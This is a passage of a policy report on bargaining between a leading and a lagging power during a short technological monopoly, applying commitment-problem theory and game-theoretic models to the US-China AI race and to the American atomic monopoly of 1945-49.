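# What a leading power can credibly offer rivals during a brief technological monopoly

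## Why a leader's promises to its rivals may not be believed

A technological monopoly is a period in which only one state has a working version of a technology. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A lead is a looser and more common situation, in which one state, the leader, is ahead of a rival, the laggard, that can still compete. In artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, the United States is the leader and China is the laggard.

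Suppose a state is one to four years ahead in a technology that could decide wars, and it wants its rival to hold back, for example by not building a bomb or by not training AI systems beyond a certain capability. In AI, the deal might be a pacing agreement, in which both sides slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The leader has to offer its rival something in return, but most of what it can offer would come only after the rival has stopped.

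The lagging state can also be the one making the demand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds an AI system able to do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if American development continues. To avoid war, the two governments settle on a mostly one-sided deal in which China checks that American development is moving slowly, and perhaps also receives the previous generation of models or a share of American growth. Although China made the demand, it still has to rely on what a stronger state will do later.

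*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI restraint and the growth of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models), distinguishes two measures of a leader's advantage. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the laggard is now. Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. The two can differ considerably, because a laggard that is adding chips quickly or picking up ideas from the leader covers the same ground faster than the leader did. Catch-up time is probably more important for bargaining, since it limits how long a pause the leader can agree to without losing its lead.

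### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly to both sides, some settlement should nearly always exist that both would prefer to fighting. He gives two reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so.

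His simplest illustration has two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealing often keeps people honest, but it doesn't help here because a man who trusts wrongly may not live to deal again.

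Shifts in power create the same trouble between states. A state that will be much stronger next year cannot bind itself today not to use that strength in bargaining then. Fearon's argument holds even if both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid war. Even if the weakening state does not expect an invasion, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not press too hard in the Balkans when its army was larger. Such a promise was hardly worth proposing, because everyone could see that nobody would be able to enforce it. He claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

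*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that one mechanism lies behind several kinds of breakdown, including coups, civil wars and wars between states. A party whose power is about to grow must offer a rival that is strong now at least as much as the rival could secure by acting today. It can hand over some of this at once but must promise the rest. The rival will believe only promises that leave the party with at least what it could later take by force, because everyone knows that it won't settle for less once it is strong. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the immediate transfer and the believable promises together are worth less than what the rival could secure now, so the rival acts while it can. Formal models quantify how large and fast the shift must be.

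A laggard in a technology race is in the position of Powell's rival. It may be weaker, but for a limited time it can still catch up, steal, sabotage or threaten. If it accepts limits, it gives up that chance now in return for promised benefits that would come later, from a state that no longer needs its cooperation. A laggard may therefore refuse the deal and keep racing for the same reason that Powell's rival may choose war, even though both choices are wasteful.

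Bargains are especially hard to reach when they involve a source of future bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides wanted to avoid. A rival asked to halt its AI programme faces a similar problem, because halting would weaken its position in every later negotiation.

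### What a leader can promise

The easiest promise for a leader to make is that it will not use its technology against its rivals, since it gives up none of its capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. Rivals may doubt such a pledge because the leader would still be able, and tempted, to break it.

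A leader can also promise benefit sharing, which means giving others some of the gains from a technology, such as older AI models or money, without much changing the balance of power. The laggard can check how much it receives, which makes this better than a pledge of good conduct, but the leader can stop delivering. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think rivals should strike such a bargain before anyone knows who will win. In their example, the United States and China each agree to share if they are the one to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Each would agree because a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources is worth more to it than a 20% chance of all of it. Once superintelligence exists, the winner has no incentive to share. Their argument gives both sides a good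 reason to sign, but it assumes that the agreement would bind the winner, and in Fearon's account rivals lack a way to make such agreements binding.

Power sharing goes further by giving rivals capabilities or decision rights that change who is stronger, such as a vote in an international authority of the kind the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Fearon's theory explains why a rising state might want to do this, since giving away part of its new strength may prevent an attack. He gives the same explanation for the old European practice of "compensation," in which a power that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. A say in control is the hardest promise for a leader to take back, because the laggard now has the means to object. It also requires the leader to give up the most, because the laggard may use what it receives to overtake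 the leader, who would then have to worry about whether the laggard will keep its own promises.

One way to limit that danger is a staged transfer, in which each side gives something up in steps so that neither is ever badly exposed. Powell recounts a result of Fearon's that supports the idea. States that trade territory in slices need not fight if each slice changes their military odds only slightly. Trouble comes when a slice shifts the odds sharply, for example because it contains a mountain pass. The order of the steps therefore matters, and so does whether the technology includes a single capability that would suddenly change the balance.

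### Why a laggard might believe it

A laggard might believe a promise if the leader would still gain from keeping it. The gain usually proposed is a good reputation, but Patell and Guest do not put much weight on it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country profits. Foreign governments can withhold future cooperation, but a state that has outgrown them may not need it. Financial incentives have the same weakness, because a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Expensive gestures of goodwill made in advance do not help either, because a leader with aggressive plans has even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm for the time being, and would make the same gestures. Governments also change, so even a laggard that trusts the leader's present government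 knows little about the next one.

A leader's promises are more believable when it fears the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes from a game-theoretic analysis that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks the harm from losing control of such a system outweighs the benefit of being first. A leader that believes this would keep the bargain out of self-interest, but its rivals would still have to be convinced that the belief is sincere.

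A laggard with nuclear weapons may also believe a leader's promise because it can still punish a breach. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that very capable AI would give no state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, because the defender has too many countermeasures, such as decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, a nuclear-armed laggard keeps a last resort however far it falls behind in AI. But nuclear retaliation is a crude threat. It isn't credible as a response to a late delivery of AI models, so deterrence makes a promise not to destroy a rival far more believable than a promise to share AI with it. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, so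 Fearon's argument will do little to reassure a government that expects its deterrent to fail.

Patell and Guest also consider creating a smaller punishment on purpose. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as security. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody knows what amount would be enough, and that a state strong enough to overpower its rival might take the chips back.

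The remaining reason to believe a leader's promise is that the leader has limited its own ability to break it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps taken now that make a later betrayal difficult or impossible. The leader might build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to help with an attack no matter who asks. A laggard convinced that the leader had done this would not need to trust the leader's character. But developers do not know how to make refusals reliable, and a system that refuses today might help to build a successor that does not. The laggard would also have to be sure that the leader had no other system in a secret data centre.

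That last difficulty is one of verification, or checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. The laggard can use verification to learn when to use whatever leverage it has left. If it has none, verification is of little use, because checking does not itself give the leader a motive to comply.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they drop the assumption that everyone knows the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Real rivals are unsure of that, and modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. A leader that wants its rival to accept limits must offer more reassurance, because a government may feel safe enough not to attack without feeling nearly safe enough to stop its own programme.

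### Atomic weapons and AI

Nuclear history is useful here because a leader made offers, a laggard answered, and historians can compare what each side expected with what happened. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) finds that nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses and demand great resources and expertise, and that some people regard both as a threat to human survival. He also notes that some American policymakers expected their nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, to continue indefinitely or at least for the foreseeable future.

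Private companies build frontier AI models, whereas governments built the atomic bomb, so a government that promises restraint in AI must also bind firms it does not own. Rivals may not distinguish between the government and those firms. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival that sees companies this way will hold Washington responsible for what they do.

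AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and guard, while an AI model consists of digital files, so anyone who steals the files has the model. A laggard can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. A leader may therefore lose its advantage without any agreement, and a model is very hard to recall once handed over. Chips and data centres are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and two governments may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

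Commerce has driven AI, whereas military uses dominated the early politics of nuclear technology. AI's civilian value gives the leader more to share, but it also means that both sides give up more by showing restraint. It makes compliance harder to check, too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector who looks closely enough to find military work will therefore also see many commercial secrets.

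### Whether a short lead helps or hurts

The same reasoning supports two opposed expectations. One is that a short lead makes agreement easier. The leader's offer will be worthless once the laggard has its own version in a few years, so the leader has a strong reason to trade early. Its promises should also be easier to believe because, as Patell and Guest note, a rival that expects the advantage to pass needs assurances that last only until it does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds a stronger self-interested case for a moratorium where the winner's advantage is smaller. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one state absolute dominance. In Powell's terms, that would be a series of small shifts in power rather than the large, rapid ones that break deals.

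A short lead may instead make a deal harder to reach. A laggard that foresees parity in three years can wait for it, and limits signed today might freeze it in second place. The leader resembles Fearon's declining state, because its position worsens every year and it cannot be sure the laggard will respect any limits once the two are equal. This gives the leader a motive to use its advantage while it exists, in the extreme case by going to war. More plausibly, it tries for lock-in, turning a temporary lead into an advantage that lasts after rivals have caught up technically. The laggard can see this motive and trusts the leader less because of it. A short lead also leaves little room to pause, since a leader that rivals could catch in six months cannot stop for a year.

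Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to race and argued that its lead should be long. A "healthy lead", he wrote, would let the United States use part of it for safety and negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not respond while the lead grew. They also object that it assumes the United States would still want a safety regime when it no longer had to bargain for one, which is the commitment problem again.

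If a short lead makes a leader's promises easier to believe, we would expect leaders to make their best offers as parity approaches, and laggards to accept them. If it makes them harder to believe, we would expect laggards to keep talking while they build their own technology, and leaders to deploy what they have instead of trading it away. Both expectations could also be right, but about different promises. A laggard might well believe a promise of three years' restraint from a leader whose advantage will last three years, and still refuse a permanent limit on its own programme.

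## How the size and length of a lead change which deals hold

Powell's argument implies that states can bargain over some leads but not others. The numerical example below follows Powell's reasoning to show which leads allow a bargain and what changes that. The numbers are arbitrary, chosen for this report, and describe no real pair of states.

### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The prize stands for whatever they compete over, such as territory, markets or influence. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a gain next period at 90% of the same gain today. Receiving 1 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Conflict lowers what each side gets by 0.05 a period.

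The laggard has one chance to stop the lead from arising, by sabotage, war or a crash programme of its own. Taking it would secure 0.40 of the prize permanently, or 0.35 after costs. That is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 today, so the laggard will refuse any deal worth less.

Suppose the laggard holds back and the lead turns out to be lasting, either because the laggard never catches up or because the leader achieves lock-in. The laggard's strength falls to 0.10, meaning that it could hold only a tenth of the prize in a conflict. The leader could take the other 0.90 at a cost of 0.05, so it will never settle for less than 0.85. The laggard can therefore believe a promise of 0.15 a period but nothing higher. The leader can also hand over the whole prize in the current period, before its strength grows. The most it can credibly offer is:

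1 + 0.15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.35

The laggard acts because it expects 3.5 from conflict and only 2.35 from the deal. The leader would also have been better off giving the laggard 3.5, since that would have left the leader 6.5, whereas conflict leaves it 0.55 a period, worth 5.5. The deal fails only because the leader cannot credibly promise the remaining 1.15.

Now suppose that the leader cannot lock in its advantage and the lead ends after five periods. The laggard's strength then returns to 0.40. The leader could then take 0.60 at a cost of 0.05, so the laggard can believe a promise of up to 0.45 a period. The five periods at 0.15 are worth 0.15 × 3.686 = 0.553 today, and the later periods at 0.45 are worth 0.45 × 5.314 = 2.391. With the first payment of 1, peace is worth up to about 3.94 to the laggard, which is enough for a deal to hold. For a lead of n periods,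 the total is 2.35 + 2.7 × 0.9ⁿ.

| How long the lead lasts | Most the laggard can expect from a deal | Compared with 3.5 from acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 3.94 | The deal can hold |
| 8 periods | 3.51 | The deal can just hold |
| 9 periods | 3.40 | The deal fails |
| For good | 2.35 | The deal fails |

This result depends mainly on the assumption about lock-in, because a short lead helps only if the leader can do nothing irreversible while it lasts. If the leader could use its five periods to seize a permanent advantage, the laggard would be back at 2.35, however soon it expected to catch up technically.

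How far the laggard's strength falls also matters. A deal over a lasting lead would hold if it fell only to about 0.23 instead of 0.10. Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear weapons limit what the leader in AI can extract from a rival. If so, 0.10 is too low for China or the United States.

A deal over a lasting lead would hold if each side lost a little over 0.11 a period from conflict, because both would have more reason to avoid it. It would also hold if both states had a discount factor below about 0.76, since the laggard would then care mostly about the first payment. If the laggard could secure only 0.28 of the prize by acting now, it would have to accept the 2.35. A laggard that has already missed its best chance to stop the leader is in roughly that position.

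The simplifying assumption that the laggard has a single chance to act makes the deal look easier than it is. It rules out taking the first payment and then acting anyway, but a real laggard could take the money and carry on with its research.

### Sharing older discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies a laggard that can return to the race at any time. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the bargain it examines resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons were to get help with civilian nuclear technology.

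In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which reduces its payoff by 1. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A breakthrough called "transformative AI" decides the contest, but neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge, which is safe to use because the leader has already tested it.

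The payoffs make each state want to lead. The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while the leader keeps the full benefit of any discovery only it has. In every period after one state reaches transformative AI, that state receives a reward and the other incurs a penalty.

Without an agreement, the states usually race. They can instead agree that the laggard will do no research and that the leader will hand over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. When the leader reaches the breakthrough, it keeps that discovery to itself. A threat that game theorists call a grim trigger enforces the deal. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

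The leader gains because it is sure to win and no longer has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but its knowledge keeps growing at no cost.

Whether both sides keep the deal depends on the gap between them. In the main numerical case, research yields a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the breakthrough is ten discoveries away on average. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard defects because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. With a gap of two, or about five periods of research, both keep the deal. With a gap of three or more, the leader defects because it would probably win a race anyway and sees no reason to give its knowledge away.

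Stafford and Trager find that a lead can be too small to bargain over easily, because a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. This differs from the worked example, where a shorter lead always seemed easier to bargain over.

Surprisingly, higher stakes make this bargain easier to reach. In the numerical case, the loser incurs a penalty of 4 in every period after the breakthrough. If the penalty is only 1, no bargain is possible at any gap, because the laggard would always concede but the leader does not fear a race enough to share anything.

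The effect of the gap also depends on the model's other quantities. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without an offer. If accidents would do great harm, the leader may keep sharing with even a distant laggard, only to stop it from doing research. If ordinary advances bring very large benefits, both states race regardless of the gap. This last result is discouraging for AI because ordinary advances already have great commercial value. However, nobody has measured the model's quantities for real states.

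### Why money does not work as well

A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager tested this in a version of the model where the leader transfers wealth but no knowledge. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard does not, so the gap widens. The leader then has less to fear from a race and will pay less to avoid one. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, so the leader stops paying.

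The laggard can foresee this and would do better to break the deal shortly before that point, while it can still compete. The leader, expecting this, has no reason to keep paying until the laggard defects, so it would stop earlier still. Each side plans to leave earlier than the other in this way until no deal is possible. A single large payment in advance does not help, because the laggard can take it and keep racing.

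Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to compete. The laggard is as able to resume the race in the hundredth period as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep its word. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller reaches a similar conclusion without using a model. He writes that rewards work best when they are continuous, depend on good behaviour and come in an agreement designed to leave little incentive to renege.

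Payments can still work when discoveries are rare, because the gap widens so slowly that the laggard can expect many years of income. In some cases payments work and sharing does not. Sharing has the clearest advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is far off.

Stafford and Trager also mention that a leader could let the laggard use its AI without revealing how it works. This seems closer to giving money than to sharing knowledge. A country that rents access to American models benefits from them but doesn't get better at building its own, and the leader can cut it off. A leader worried about its security will prefer to offer access because the laggard stays dependent on it, but that dependence also makes the offer less believable.

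### What happens when the states cannot see each other's work

The basic model assumes that each state knows what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one side at a time. In one version the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of what it learns without revealing itself, and an accident would also expose it, but with luck it may reach the breakthrough first. In some cases the temptation to cheat is so strong that the leader refuses to share. In others the laggard would not cheat even though nobody could catch it directly, because secret research is not worthwhile when the breakthrough is far away or when accidents are likely or very harmful.

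In the other version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to share on a timetable, one discovery every so many periods. The deal can still hold, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal then collapses even though nobody has broken it. Stafford and Trager did not test the case in which neither side can see the other's discoveries, which is probably closer to the situation of two governments with secret programmes.

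More information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed. When states learn how capable their rivals are, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically to win. On balance, openness lowers the risk of disaster unless a small advantage in performance is nearly enough to guarantee victory.

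A more basic limit of the knowledge-sharing bargain is that the model ends with the breakthrough. The laggard agrees to lose, but the winner makes no promise about how it will behave afterward. The laggard accepts because racing would probably end in the same loss and use more resources. A government that regards losing as a threat to its survival may also want some assurance about the winner's conduct, perhaps in a deal made before anyone has won. The model also leaves out war and sabotage.

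### When both sides fear the technology

In Stafford and Trager's model, transformative AI is a prize for whoever gets it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for the winner losing control of what it has built, which would be ruinous for everyone. Each of two states chooses once between pausing and racing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured on the same scale. If C is 3, for example, a state considers losing control three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

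A state prefers to pause, provided its rival also pauses, if:

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. B reflects how much a state gains by racing against a rival that has paused, and B is larger when the states are more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence.

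The formula makes each state's threshold depend on its rival's chances of winning, so a lead moves the two thresholds apart. When the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty (B = 1.5), two level states will both accept a mutual pause once C reaches about 1.6. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, it will accept a mutual pause however small it thinks the danger is, because it expects to win without taking risks. The laggard will accept only if C is at least about 3.6, because cutting corners is its one real chance of winning.

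This is the reverse of what Stafford and Trager found, where a laggard becomes more willing to cooperate as it falls further behind. The results differ because their laggard receives something for staying out, whereas in the 2026 model the winner takes everything, so a laggard that pauses and loses safely gets zero. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a leader can't expect a distant laggard to join a moratorium out of prudence alone. The leader will have to offer the laggard something in return or make losing less bad. In the level case, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

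Accepting a mutual pause is also much easier than pausing alone. In the same level case, a state whose rival is racing will pause only if C is about 8.9 or more. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this the world of "Trust". In another region, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

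Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, found a similar division with a simpler model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first. What matters is whether

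(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

is larger than c. If accelerating alone would raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, the expression equals a quarter of the difference between first and second prize. When that exceeds the shared cost, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the classic prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is larger, two normal programmes are a stable outcome, but two accelerated ones are stable as well, so each country needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

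The RAND model has no leader or laggard, so it cannot be used to work out which gap is best. In its repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those returns count for more, and the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the normal pace as long as they earn more that way than when both accelerate. Stafford and Trager's bargain also works best when the breakthrough is distant. If a leader waits until superintelligence is visibly close, its offer may therefore no longer work, even if its lead is the same size as before.

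Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks in the same way, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states. Real governments may differ, and a laggard has reason to suspect that a leader's safety warnings are meant to protect its lead.

### What the laggard can do instead

A deal has to beat whatever the laggard could get without one. In the worked example, that was worth 3.5, but the real value depends on the laggard's alternatives. The least drastic is to keep racing, which is expensive but requires no trust and leaves the laggard free to bargain later.

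A laggard may do better still by copying. Mueller suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, take what it can through espionage and then use the technology more effectively. In that case, attacking American AI projects would be self-defeating, because China would want to copy their work. Copying also reduces the value of Stafford and Trager's bargain, since a laggard will give up little for older discoveries that it can steal or obtain by distillation. But copying shortens leads, and in the worked example a shorter lead made the leader's promises more believable.

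The laggard could also try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think the threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects.

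How much a sabotage threat helps a laggard considering a deal depends on how long the laggard can keep making it. If the laggard can sabotage the leader only now, the leader has to offer more for a deal, but its later promises are no more believable. A laggard that can still sabotage the leader years later can hold it to those promises. In the worked example, that lasting ability would be equivalent to keeping the laggard's strength at 0.23 or more throughout the lead, which is enough for a deal to hold even if the lead never ended.

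Critics doubt the threat would work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that nobody can say clearly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be the point at which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. MIRI replies that waiting until then would leave very little time to respond, and that companies will approach that point in small steps, none of which looks like a reason to attack. MIRI also considers the argument about inspections circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat to get inside its rival's laboratories but would need to see inside them before it could make a credible threat.

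*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the deterrence proposal assumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. If security improves beyond that, physical attack may be the only threat rivals have left. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes that situation as dangerously unstable.

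MIRI also argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. If a training run is corrupted, its developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both programmes without halting either.

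This objection weakens MAIM more as a way of preventing superintelligence than as support for a bargain. Sabotage that causes a few months' delay could erase the whole lead of a power only a few months ahead, so the threat of it might be enough to make that power keep its promises. The same sabotage would achieve little against a leader several years ahead.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that the attempt to build superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM invites conflict, but it doesn't show that the threats would be credible or that states would agree on when to carry them out.

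The most extreme alternative is preventive war. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would start one over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out preventive war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

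If preventive war is as unattractive as Rendall and colleagues suggest, the laggard's alternatives are worth less than the worked example assumed, and it might settle for a modest offer. But a leader that offers almost nothing could find that its rival becomes willing to fight once the danger is obvious. The leader may also be tempted to attack. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might strike its rivals to preserve its advantage, as some Americans wanted to do to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. A laggard that takes this possibility seriously will want protection during the lead as well as a share of the benefits.

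## The American atomic monopoly and the first approaches to Moscow, 1945

For most of its four-year monopoly, the United States had very few atomic weapons. The table below lists the yearly totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* alongside the dates when American officials expected the first Soviet bomb. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

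| Year | American atomic weapons | Total power in megatons | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 1949 to 1965 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | Probably not before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | Most likely mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | Most likely mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

### What the bombs could have done

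Even these totals overstate what the United States could have used. At the end of 1946 only 23 B-29 bombers modified to carry atomic weapons were operational, and early in 1947 none of the bombs was fully assembled. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union and lacked teams to assemble the few they had. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, and someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

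Few people knew how many bombs the United States had, so most of those who argued about what to offer Moscow did not know how much the country would be giving up. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, a history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes a February 1947 meeting at which the commission's scientific advisers closed their notebooks and heard the figures read aloud, accurate only to within 20%. Two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, complained in a speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

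In 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The war plan of the time assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war, and called for strikes on 70 target areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) made the generous assumption that all the planned bombs would reach their targets. The committee concluded that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. It expected the attack to make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and to do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East. The committee still wanted the bombs used early, because nothing else could do such serious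 damage so fast.

The United States had little atomic power in 1945, and its arsenal grew fastest just before the monopoly ended, from 13 weapons to 170 in two years. By Powell's reasoning, this pattern made American promises harder to believe in the autumn of 1945, because nearly all of the country's atomic power was still to come.

### How long the monopoly would last

Robert Patterson, who became Secretary of War in late September 1945, gave Truman the range that officials were using. He wrote in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the people who had built the bomb expected the Soviet Union to make its own, without American help, within four to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the government's wartime atomic research, thought in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, while General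 Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. Patterson argued that the monopoly would end even if the longest forecast was right, and that policy should start from that fact.

In 1946, analysts at what became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Their estimates became more precise but less accurate over time. A report issued on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Washington learned of the test indirectly. On 9 September, the director of central intelligence gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, which listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr 2019).

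The analysts' forecast was wrong largely because they trusted the measures meant to prolong the lead. The United States and Britain had gained control of the main foreign sources of high-grade uranium ore and restricted exports of equipment. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only likely use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to make that much, and kept their forecast. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

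These forecasts came too late to influence the offers of 1945, but for the rest of the monopoly they gave American officials reason to think they had several years left.

### What Stalin had already ordered

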